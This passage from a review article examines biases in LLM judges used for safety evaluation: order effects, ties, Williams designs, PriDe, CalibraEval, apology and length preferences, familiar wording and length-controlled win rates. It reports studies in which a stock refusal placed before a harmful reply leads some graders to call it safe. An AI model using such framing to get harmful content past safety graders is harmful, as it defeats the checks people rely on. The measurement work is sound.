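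The "equal" option worked better when combined with what the researchers call reflection. The grader compared the summaries separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, and wrote an analysis before each verdict. Compared with the plain forced choice in the table above, the combination reduced disagreement in seven of the eight settings. In the other, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rose from 28.0% to 36.0%. Compared with the same four-part grading without an analysis or an "equal" option, the combination reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%, but that baseline was unusually poor because splitting the verdict into four criteria had itself raised disagreement in seven of the eight settings.

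Much of the improvement came from ties. With both changes, graders rated the two summaries "equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of the comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%. A grader that always answered "equal" would have no order disagreement, but it would be useless. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether people would also have rated the tied summaries equal.

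Even so, an evaluator who wants to know how many pairs are real ties has to let the judge declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal this number. A split of 60% for X and 40% for Y could mean that there are no ties, or that half of the pairs are ties, with X better in 30% of all pairs and Y better in 20%. In safety comparisons, where both replies may be plain refusals, real ties could be common.

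If the grader provides log-odds, averaging them is the best choice for most purposes. If it doesn't, evaluators comparing models can reasonably count each disagreement as half a win for each side, provided they also report the flip rate so that readers can see how many of the ties came from the order.

### Lists of three or more

Two answers have only two possible orders, so one swap covers both. Four answers have 24 orders and six have 720. The standard shortcut is rotation, which moves the first answer to the end and repeats until every answer has been in every slot once. For A, B and C, the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB. Rotation therefore needs only as many prompts as there are answers, instead of one for every possible order. Zheng and colleagues use it as a strong baseline, averaging the probability that each answer gets across the rotated prompts.

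Rotation cancels any preference for a slot, but *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) shows that it leaves in place a kind of order effect that depends on which answers come before which others. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by 4 points for each of these conditions an order meets: A comes before B, B comes before C, and C comes before A. No order can meet all three.

| Order | A before B | B before C | C before A | Bonus for A |
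|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | yes | yes | no | 8 |
| BCA | no | yes | yes | 8 |
| CAB | yes | no | yes | 8 |
| CBA | no | no | yes | 4 |
| BAC | no | yes | no | 4 |
| ACB | yes | no | no | 4 |

A's average bonus is 6 points over all six orders, 8 over the three rotations of ABC, and 4 over the three rotations of CBA. Rotating the list changes which answer comes first, but B still follows A and C still follows B if the list is read as a loop. Only reversing the list changes that. An evaluator who picks a starting order at random and averages over its rotations will therefore be too generous to A half of the time and too harsh the other half. These errors average out over many lists but still affect each verdict.

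A consistency check based on rotations can't detect the problem, because all three rotations give the same result. Yuan and Yuan prove more generally that a check using a given set of orders can't detect any bias that averaging over those orders doesn't remove.

The remedy is a set of orders known as a Williams design. For four answers, one such design is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each answer appears once in every slot, as with rotation. CDBA is ABDC backwards and DACB is BCAD backwards, so any effect of which answer comes before which cancels out. Any two answers are next to each other equally often. The design takes the same number of runs as rotation when the number of answers is even and twice as many when it is odd, so three answers require all six orders.

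Yuan and Yuan compared the designs on seven open models with six-option exam questions. They measured error as the squared distance between a design's averaged probabilities and the average over all orders. Compared with rotation, Williams orders reduced this error by 61.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 40.0% for Gemma-4-31B, the two newest models. The reductions are small in absolute terms, at 0.0050 and 0.0083, because rotation had already removed most of the order effect. Using a different starting order changed Qwen3.8-27B's final answer 14.2% of the time with rotation and 9.7% of the time with Williams orders. Across all seven models, Williams orders made such changes less frequent by 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points.

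They also had five models choose the best of four answers for each of 500 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with known correct choices. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent.

| Grader | One order | An order and its reverse | Four rotations | Four Williams orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83.9 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 82.2 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 58.4 | 61.9 | 62.0 |
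| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 55.1 | 58.4 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 42.8 | 47.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 |

Most of the gain comes from simply averaging over several orders. Going from one order to four rotations added between 2 and 13 points, while replacing the rotations with Williams orders added about one point or less. When the list has an even number of items, Williams orders need no more runs than rotations, so there is little reason not to use them, but they are unlikely to raise accuracy much for an evaluator who already rotates.

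Yuan and Yuan's eight preregistered tests support the same reading. Five failed, including the test of accuracy on the exam questions, where Williams orders beat rotation by 0.69 points on average but missed the significance threshold (p = 0.027 against a limit of 0.01). Another failed test asked whether circular effects explain why rotation sometimes does worse than randomly chosen orders paired with their reverses. The other three concerned transfer between grading prompts and forecasts from a small sample. The test of the 61.2% and 40.0% reductions passed. There is therefore good evidence that Williams orders bring a model closer to its own average over all orders, but it is much less certain that this makes its answers correct more often.

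### Estimating the preference once

Running every comparison in several orders multiplies the cost. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, measures the slot preference on a small sample and then subtracts it everywhere else. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a slot is proportional to a prior for that slot multiplied by the model's real belief in the answer there:

p(slot) ∝ prior(slot) × belief(answer in that slot)

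The procedure has three steps:

1. Take a small share of the items, such as 5%, and run each in every rotation.
2. Average each slot's log-probability over the rotations. Every answer has been in every slot, so the beliefs contribute equally to all slots and any remaining difference is the prior.
3. Run the other items once, in a single order, and divide each slot's probability by its prior.

With two answers, the prior is b. If the sample gives b = 1.0 and a new pair has log-odds of 1.4 for the first answer, the corrected value is 0.4. For 1,000 pairs, PriDe needs 1,050 runs, while a full swap needs 2,000. The arithmetic is the same as in a blank-input correction, but PriDe's reference consists of real answers whose evidence cancels by construction, so it doesn't require the assumption that a blank is neutral.

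PriDe's drawback is that it assumes one prior suits every item. Zheng and colleagues found that a model's preferences were moderately similar across subjects and that an estimate from one subject worked fairly well in others. In Yuan and Yuan's grading test, PriDe raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 49.1% to 54.4%, but left Qwen3.8-27B at 83.9% and Gemma-4-31B within half a point of its starting value. Averaging over four orders gave higher accuracy than PriDe for all five graders. PriDe removes only the average slot preference, whereas averaging also evens out order effects that differ from item to item.

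CalibraEval replaces the single constant with a flexible curve. For each pair in its sample, it records the probability of the label A in three versions of the prompt: the original, one with the answers printed in the opposite order but keeping their labels, and one with the labels exchanged. Call these s₀, s₁ and s₂. The method looks for a function g that makes the following sum as small as possible over the sample:

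[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

The first term is there to make the two corrected probabilities add up to 1, as they should, because A refers to the other answer after the labels are exchanged. The second term is zero when the printed order makes no difference. A function that always returned 0.5 would satisfy both terms, so the third term prevents this by rewarding a difference between s₀ and s₂. If one original probability is higher than another, its corrected value must also not be the lower of the two. The method needs no human labels. It fits g at the observed probabilities by gradient descent and then fills in the values between them.

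Li and colleagues tested CalibraEval on six graders and three benchmarks. They used Fleiss's kappa to measure agreement between verdicts on the reordered prompts, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The table gives averages over the benchmarks.

| Grader | No correction | Blank input | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
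| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 11.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.7 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

The blank-input correction made all six graders less consistent. Two blank answers evidently don't reveal the slot preference a grader shows with real ones. CalibraEval gave the best average for every grader, but GPT-4o gained only 0.4 points. Accuracy also improved modestly. For GPT-3.5 on RewardBench, it rose from 65.3% to 67.1% with CalibraEval and to 66.4% with PriDe.

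Because the flexible curve g preserves order, A wins whenever its original probability is above a single cut-off and loses whenever it is below. Some constant shift would produce the same winners, so the curve's extra flexibility affects only the stated confidence. CalibraEval can still choose a better cut-off than PriDe, but neither method can correct a verdict that is wrong for reasons particular to that pair.

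### Reordering the options in a rubric

Xu and colleagues tested six open models on four datasets for position preferences in rubric lists. They put a five-point rubric in ten orders, five rotations and the same five reversed, so that each score appeared twice in each position. An unbiased grader would then choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B preferred the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions almost evenly.

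Averaging over the ten orders removes the position preference by design, but it may not make the scores agree better with human ratings. To test this, Xu and colleagues compared the average with ten runs in the usual order, measuring how well each method's scores correlated with human scores on two datasets. Reordering improved the correlation in 8 of the 12 combinations of grader and dataset and never clearly reduced it. The largest gain was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B.

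They conclude that reordering improves agreement mainly for strongly biased graders. The relationship is fairly loose. Gemma-3-12B had the second-strongest position preference but gained nothing on one of the two datasets, while Qwen3.5-27B had a much weaker preference and gained 0.076 on the same data. One explanation is that a position preference matters only if it pushes scores away from the human ones. In the usual order, a grader that prefers the last option favors high scores, but this does little harm to a correlation if it raises all scores alike.

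Evaluators can get most of the gain with fewer than ten orders. Averaging over three orders recovered about 70% of the gain from all ten, and averaging over five recovered about 87%. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set. Repeating the usual order ten times recovered only 8%. Changes to the prompt were less effective. Telling the grader to ignore the order had almost no effect, and adding two worked examples as reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third.

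On the datasets with four competing answers per prompt, reordering also changed the best-scoring answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may be broken ties, since two answers often get the same single whole-number score but seldom the same average of ten. Either way, a developer who uses rubric scores to choose among several answers would often choose a different one.

If a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended on its place in the list, and the average shifted by as much as 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Fixing the order of the score options doesn't remove this effect, so the evaluator has to vary both orders.

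### When there is only one reply to grade

Most safety graders judge one reply at a time, so there are no candidates to swap. An evaluator can reorder only the labels, the rubric classes or the list of hazard categories. Averaging over these orders cancels a preference for a position in the list, but not the grader's label prior, which is its preference for a particular label wherever that label appears.

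In the earlier example, the reply has evidence of +0.5 for "unsafe" and the grader has a label prior of −1.5. If the grader also favours whichever label the prompt lists first, by 0.4, the log-odds of "unsafe" are 0.5 − 1.5 − 0.4 = −1.4 when "safe" comes first and 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.6 when "unsafe" comes first. Averaging the two cancels the position preference but not the label prior, so the result is −1.0 and the verdict is still "safe", although the evidence favours "unsafe".

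A single reply has no counterpart with exactly the opposite evidence, so rearranging the prompt can't separate the evidence from the label prior. Huang's moral questions showed that labeling the verdicts with neutral codes such as A and B doesn't remove a preference for the verdict itself either.

Reordering is still worth trying on prompted safety graders, particularly those that choose between two classes. Five of the six models that Xu and colleagues tested had their weakest position preference with three or five options, and a stronger one with two or nine. Those tests used stories, summaries and chat answers, so the size of the effect on safety verdicts is unknown. A guard model trained on one fixed template may respond poorly to a rearranged one, so an evaluator should first test the new order on labelled replies.

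Safety evaluators could instead show the grader two replies to the same request and ask which is more harmful. Averaging over both orders would then cancel the slot preference. This would rank the tested models but wouldn't give an attack success rate, because both replies may be dangerous or both harmless.

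## Preferences for length and stock phrases

Averaging over both orders of the replies does not remove a preference for a feature of the reply itself, such as its length or an opening apology. Measuring such a preference requires two versions of a reply that differ in form but are equally harmful.

### Five edits and two tests

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) created such versions for safety comparisons in *Safer or Luckier?*. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. The researchers collected 2,303 pairs of replies from several chat models, and trained annotators marked the safer reply in each pair. Eleven graders from five model families then compared replies and answered "A", "B" or "Tie".

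The researchers tried five edits:

- **Apology** puts a sentence of apology and refusal in front of an otherwise unchanged reply.
- **Authority** adds a made-up source.
- **Halo** adds a closing offer to help with something else.
- **Verbosity** rewords the reply at greater length without adding information.
- **Position** leaves the text alone and changes which reply comes first.

Safe replies often contain apologies, sources and offers of other help, so a grader could have learned to treat these as signs of safety.

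In the first test, the grader compares a reply with an edited copy of that reply. The two are equally safe, so the right answer is a tie. The score is the edited copy's percentage of wins minus the original's. A score of 0 can mean that the grader called every pair a tie or that the two versions won equally often.

The second test resembles a real evaluation. The grader compares replies from two models. The researchers then edit every reply from one model and record how many points its win rate moves. They repeat this with the other model and average the two shifts. For every edit except position, both tests also average over the two orders of the replies.

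The table shows the results for three of the edits. Positive numbers mean a preference for the edited reply or, in the position columns, for the first slot.

| Grader | Apology: own copy | Apology: win rate | Position: own copy | Position: win rate | Length: own copy | Length: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 5 | −4 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 0 | −15 | −14 | −1 |
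| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | 1 | −23 | −9 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −11 | −29 | −12 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −1 | −16 | −5 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 64 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 0 | −12 | −5 | −1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 1 | −1 | −22 | −2 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 | 8 | −1 |

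When two copies of a text differed only in an apology, GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy at least 97% of the time (the paper also gives the margin as 98%). Eight other graders also clearly favoured the apology, and only Command R clearly favoured the copy without it. Adding a made-up source lowered win rates with most graders, by up to 8 points. A closing offer of help changed win rates by at most 2 points. Repeating a run changed win rates by less than one point, so noise can't explain the larger shifts.

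Agreement with human labels did not reliably predict which graders would resist the edits. Llama 3 70B agreed with the human labels most often, at 71%, yet it favoured the apology by 66 points. Command R Plus hardly reacted to the apology, but its 62% agreement was the joint lowest. Graders and annotators may have disagreed partly because their instructions differed. When both replies were equally safe, annotators could choose the better-written one, while graders were told to answer "Tie".

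### Why the two tests give different results

An edit can have a large effect on the first test and only a modest effect on the second. Suppose an apology adds 1 to the log-odds that a reply wins, and the grader calls a tie whenever the log-odds are between −0.5 and 0.5. When a reply faces its own copy, content adds 0 to the log-odds, so the total is 1. The apologetic copy therefore wins every time, for a score of 100.

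If two models are equally safe overall and the evidence for individual pairs is spread evenly between −5 and +5, adding 1 changes the outcome only for the close pairs. Counting a tie as half a win, the apologising model's win rate rises from 50% to 60%. The same preference therefore scores 100 on one test and 10 on the other.

The first test is good at detecting a preference, while the second better estimates how much that preference changes win rates, but only for the models tested. If two models produce many near-equal replies, an apology could move their win rates by more than 15 points. The shift could also be smaller in practice, because the second test adds the apology to all of one model's replies and none of the other's. If the share of replies with the apology differed by only 20 percentage points between the models, the shift would be roughly a fifth as large, or 3 points for GPT-4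 Turbo.

Position bias doesn't fit this explanation. A constant preference for one slot should be clearest when the two texts are identical, but GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral Large showed almost none with identical texts and shifts of 12 to 16 points with different ones. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that graders easily recognise identical texts and answer "Tie". An evaluator who checks for slot preferences by comparing a reply with itself could therefore miss most of them. Llama 3 8B and Command R did the opposite, favouring one slot strongly for identical replies and barely at all for different ones.

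In the more realistic test, most of the graders favoured the second slot. The largest shift occurred when Claude 3 Haiku was the grader: moving a model's replies from the first slot to the second raised its win rate by 29 points.

### What juries can fix

Since graders differ in their preferences, one option is to let several of them vote. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three majority-vote juries. The first contained the larger model from each family, the second contained the smaller models, and the third contained Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose Command R Plus because the edits changed its judgments least, and the other two because their judgments agreed well with people's and they favoured answers in opposite positions.

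The trio was the most robust jury and much less sensitive than a typical single grader. Its 70% agreement with the human labels was close to the best individual result. But apologies and position still affected its verdicts.

Voting cancels judges' preferences only when those preferences conflict. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B can offset each other's slot preferences, but both favour the apology. Suppose they choose the apologetic copy 46% and 66% of the time and otherwise answer "Tie", while Command R Plus always answers "Tie". If the two models' votes are independent, both choose the apology for 30% of pairs, outvoting Command R Plus. If they tend to react to the same replies, the figure could be as high as 46%. The researchers picked the three judges using results from the same tests, so the panel would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

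*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that adding graders to a jury helped little because their errors were correlated. Adding a grader with the opposite preference is likely to help more than adding another that shares the first one's preference.

### Stock phrases and newer graders

All 11 graders in the 2025 study are now old. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a partly newer set of graders, which judged one reply at a time, as in most safety evaluations. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public jailbreak benchmark and added fixed passages before or after them. They counted how many correct verdicts became wrong and compared this with how often each grader changed its verdict on an unedited reply.

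Adding a stock refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful reply still misleads some graders but has almost no effect on others. It turned 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe", while repeated grading gave different verdicts on only 0.5% of unedited replies. The same addition changed 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts, but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 0.3% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's, both within the noise.

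Running GPT-4o mini three times and taking the majority verdict barely helped, leaving the error rate at 18.2%. A different grading prompt, with instructions to ignore tone and framing and look only for usable harmful content, cut the error rate to 1.7%. The original prompt already included a warning that a refusal followed by operational detail is unsafe, but that warning alone was not enough.

A refusal also makes a claim, so these edits may change more than form. Zhou, Ye and colleagues separated additions that make a new claim from those that change only the tone, such as a disclaimer or a moral comment. The tone-only additions changed at most 2.1% of any language model grader's correct verdicts on average, although the strongest one changed 4.8% of GPT-4o mini's. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's apology also stated that the chatbot couldn't respond, so its effect may have come much more from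 this false claim than from the polite tone. The verdict is wrong either way, because the harmful text is still there.

### The dispute over length

Early studies reported that graders preferred longer answers more strongly than people did. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant object that these studies lengthened answers in ways that could also have changed their quality. When they lengthened answers without changing their meaning, no grader's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. Seven of the 11 graders chose the original answer more often than its longer version.

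Their result probably understates the effect of length, because the grading prompt nearly gave the graders the answer to the length test. One of its two worked examples showed a reply next to a longer paraphrase of itself, with "Tie" as the correct answer.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) provides a stronger test with newer graders. The researchers took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and padded either the better or the worse answer with redundant sentences. For comparison, they also added invented citations and swapped the order of the answers. The table shows how many more verdicts per 100 changed after each edit than when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The first two graders date from 2024 or earlier and the rest from 2026.

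| Grader | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer | Invented citation on better answer | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 | 7 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 14 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 | 29 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 | 31 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 | 35 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 | 29 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 | 26 | 6 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo often switched to the worse answer when that answer was padded, in line with the early studies. The 2026 graders rarely did, but they switched away from the better answer when it was padded, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. A test that pads only the worse answer would therefore find almost no length bias in them, because a grader that penalizes padding would just become more confident in its correct verdict.

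It is debatable whether this dislike is a bias. Both answers in these pairs were correct, and the better one was better mainly because it was clearer, so padding could have made it worse. The citations could have too, since some were implausible. In a safety comparison, padding should not affect the judgment, because redundant sentences don't make a reply more or less harmful.

The size of the effect also depends on the grader and the language. Yang, Hou and Yang used a fixed passage of harmless padding to measure length bias, and found a bias of 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for much stronger MiniMax models. *BabelJudge* (2026) reports that one grader's susceptibility to redundant length was 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi.

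Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) make the strongest claim that length no longer matters, in *Reliability without Validity*. They audited 21 graders from nine providers and measured length bias on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human votes. The correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the grader's verdict was below 0.011 for every grader. They caution against generalising, because they used one grading prompt for all comparisons and suppressed the graders' reasoning.

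Another reason for caution is that the audit's correlations with length are surprisingly close to zero. All 21 are positive and lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103, but with 2,391 comparisons, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.02 in either direction, even if length has no effect. The calculation may not have reversed the length difference when the answers swapped places, which would make the two orders largely cancel. The human votes add to the doubt. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted 67.4% of MT-Bench's votes from the form of the answers alone. The audited graders agreed with those votes about 80% of the time or more (leaving out ties), so their verdicts would probably show some trace of form too, though not necessarily of length.

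Even a correct correlation of zero between length and score wouldn't show that graders ignore length. Longer answers usually contain both more information and more padding. If a grader rewards the information and penalises the padding, the two effects can cancel in the overall correlation, but an evaluator would still see large effects after changing only the information or only the padding. This also complicates statistical adjustments for length, which usually rely on natural differences between answers.

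Most of the results are compatible given these differences. Older and smaller graders rewarded length, part of the early effect probably came from extra content, and recent graders tend to penalise redundant words. The audit's near-zero figures are the hardest to reconcile with the rest, and the least informative about the effect of longer wording with the same content. For safety verdicts, the best direct evidence is still the small effect that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found, though they measured it with old graders and a prompt that made the test easier.

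### Familiar wording

Graders may also prefer wording to which they assign high probability. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so more predictable text has lower perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model typically gave each token a probability of one half, and a perplexity of 4 means one quarter.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's scores for summaries with those of experts. The summaries that GPT-4 rated highest had lower perplexity than those the experts rated highest. GPT-4 also gave higher scores when the source article was more predictable, but the experts did not.

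Predictable text is often fluent, and fluent text may deserve a higher score. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Oi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) therefore subtracted the human score from the grader's score for each text and correlated the difference with the text's probability. A positive correlation means that the grader overrates probable text relative to human scores. They found a positive correlation in GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B, both for descriptions of data and for grammar corrections.

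This preference is easy to confuse with a grader's favouritism towards its own writing. A model usually assigns high probability to its own text, so a grader that favours probable text will seem to favour itself. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) separated the two by splitting answer pairs according to whether the grader had written one of the answers. Nearly all the graders favoured lower-perplexity answers in both groups, which suggests that the wording matters more than who wrote it.

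Some apparent self-preference comes from the grader's uncertainty about which answer is right. An uncertain grader will sometimes wrongly choose its own answer, but it may make the same mistake with a similar answer from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses such answers as a control and attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference, on average, to this uncertainty.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether graders favor answers from their own model family, with no grader judging its own text. Four graders, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, compared answers from smaller models of the same families in both orders. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so the Qwen grader could have preferred them on quality alone. The researchers therefore compared how different graders treated the same family's answers. Qwen answers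 received 62.0% support from the Qwen grader and 54.4% from the other three. Across the four families, answers received an average of 6.7 points more support from their own family's grader than from the others.

Familiar wording may explain much of the graders' preference for answers from their own model family. Those answers had a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for the others. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. The reduction doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, since something else may make answers both more predictable and better. They also measured probability on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

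Other results suggest that probability only partly explains graders' preferences. In comparisons between English and Chinese answers, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, and one grader still favoured English when the difference in perplexity was the same. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two 7-billion-parameter model families through the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The models' own stories became more predictable, but their preference for the more predictable of two stories showed almost no increase. The estimates rule out an increase of more than about 5 points, even for the pairs that differed most. Training also made the models more sensitive to story length and order.

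These studies used summaries, chat answers, stories and similar tasks, so they don't show how familiar wording affects safety verdicts. Familiar wording could contribute to the apology effect, because stock refusals are very predictable text. Researchers could test this by having a judge grade the same harmful reply twice, once with a stock apology in front of it and once with an unusually worded refusal. If only the stock apology made the reply seem safer, the familiar wording would be responsible, and if both did, the claim to refuse would be the more likely cause.

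## Adjusting verdicts for length and phrasing

Testing a grader on a blank input or swapping the replies can't correct its preference for longer replies or for apologies. A blank input has neither feature, so we can't use it to measure how the grader reacts to them, and swapping the replies doesn't change their length or wording.

The correction therefore needs an estimate of how much the feature shifts the grader's verdicts. Most of the difficulty is in separating that effect from real differences between the replies.

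### The length-controlled win rate

The best-known correction comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both reply to each instruction, and a grader based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's reply is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the win rate depends heavily on the length of the replies. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of the time against its own standard replies when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

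Their remedy is a logistic regression on the grader's preferences. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, it is

log-odds that m wins = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

Here θ is a model's general quality, φ is the effect of length, γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects a given model. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional increase in length has a smaller effect. The length-controlled win rate is the average probability of a win across all instructions, computed with the length term set to zero.

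As an example of the arithmetic without the instruction term, suppose a new model's reply is one unit longer than the baseline's on 800 prompts and one unit shorter on 200.

| New model's reply | Prompts | Wins | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 800 | 517 | 64.6% | +0.6 |
| Shorter | 200 | 54 | 27.0% | −1.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 571 | 57.1% | |

If q is the difference in quality and c is the length coefficient, then q + c = 0.6 and q − c = −1.0. So c is 0.8 and q is −0.2. At equal length the log-odds are −0.2, so the new model, which was ahead in the raw figures, has a win rate of 45%.

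The next table shows what the adjustment did to AlpacaEval win rates, in percent, when the tested models received different instructions about length.

| Tested model | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Raw gap | Adjusted: concise | Adjusted: detailed | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
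| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 6.2 |

The effect of the instructions almost disappears for Mixtral and shrinks a lot for GPT-4 Turbo. But for the older GPT-4, the gap between concise and detailed replies falls only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grows slightly. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since a concise reply can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) likewise found that changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

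The adjusted ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous replies. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). This is decent evidence that the grader rewarded length more than people did in chat, but it isn't evidence about safety verdicts.

The length adjustment has a loophole, because its regression can't separate replies that lost because they were short from replies that were both short and bad. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 replies and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to the replies' shortness. Penalizing large length coefficients lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

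### The UK AI Security Institute's models

Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (a different Dubois) extend the regression to several graders at once. Combining their terms for a yes-or-no safety verdict gives

log-odds of "unsafe" = intercept + grader + tested model + (grader × tested model) + slope(grader) × length

The grader term measures how strict a grader is overall, and the tested-model term is the result the evaluator wants. The interaction has a separate value for each combination of grader and tested model, so it can show whether a grader favours models from its own family. Each grader also has its own slope for length. For pairwise verdicts, length is the difference in tokens between the two answers, and a term for the pair of models replaces the tested-model term.

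The slopes come from a shared distribution, so the estimate for a grader with few verdicts draws partly on data from the other graders. The method is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible values for every term, which UK AISI considers useful when data are scarce or noisy.

The most useful feature here is that people can be among the graders. Suppose the slope is 0.5 per 100 words for the automated grader and 0.1 for human experts on the same replies. The experts don't share the extra 0.4, but the 0.1 may reflect longer replies being better. An evaluator could then lower the automated grader's slope to 0.1 instead of zero. Without the human slope, a positive slope for the automated grader wouldn't show bias, because longer replies might deserve higher scores.

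*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies this idea to simulated ratings of how appropriately language learners phrase requests. Polite requests use more words, so length is partly what the test is meant to measure. Length correlated 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the model scores. The paper therefore regresses the gap between model and human scores on length. For each additional standard deviation of length (9.5 words), the model scores rose 0.23 points more than the human scores. Controlling for length in the model scores alone would also have removed the part of the length effect that human raters shared.

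Dubois and colleagues also use their model to estimate how well graders would agree if they were equally strict. They subtract each grader's strictness from its predicted scores and recompute the agreement. In their example, agreement rises from below zero to a much higher level, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the ICML 2026 version of this work, presents such simulations as a way to correct for biases without running the graders again.

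All the examples in both versions use simulated data, and the 2025 version follows a fictional researcher who grades open-ended answers. These examples show that the method recovers effects its designers built into the data. Neither version tests whether the method makes a real safety score more accurate.

They mention a common convention that treats a grader effect as negligible if it is within 0.18 of zero on the log-odds scale. This convention needs care in safety work because, near a rate of 50%, a shift of 0.18 is 4.5 percentage points, which could easily exceed the difference between two models.

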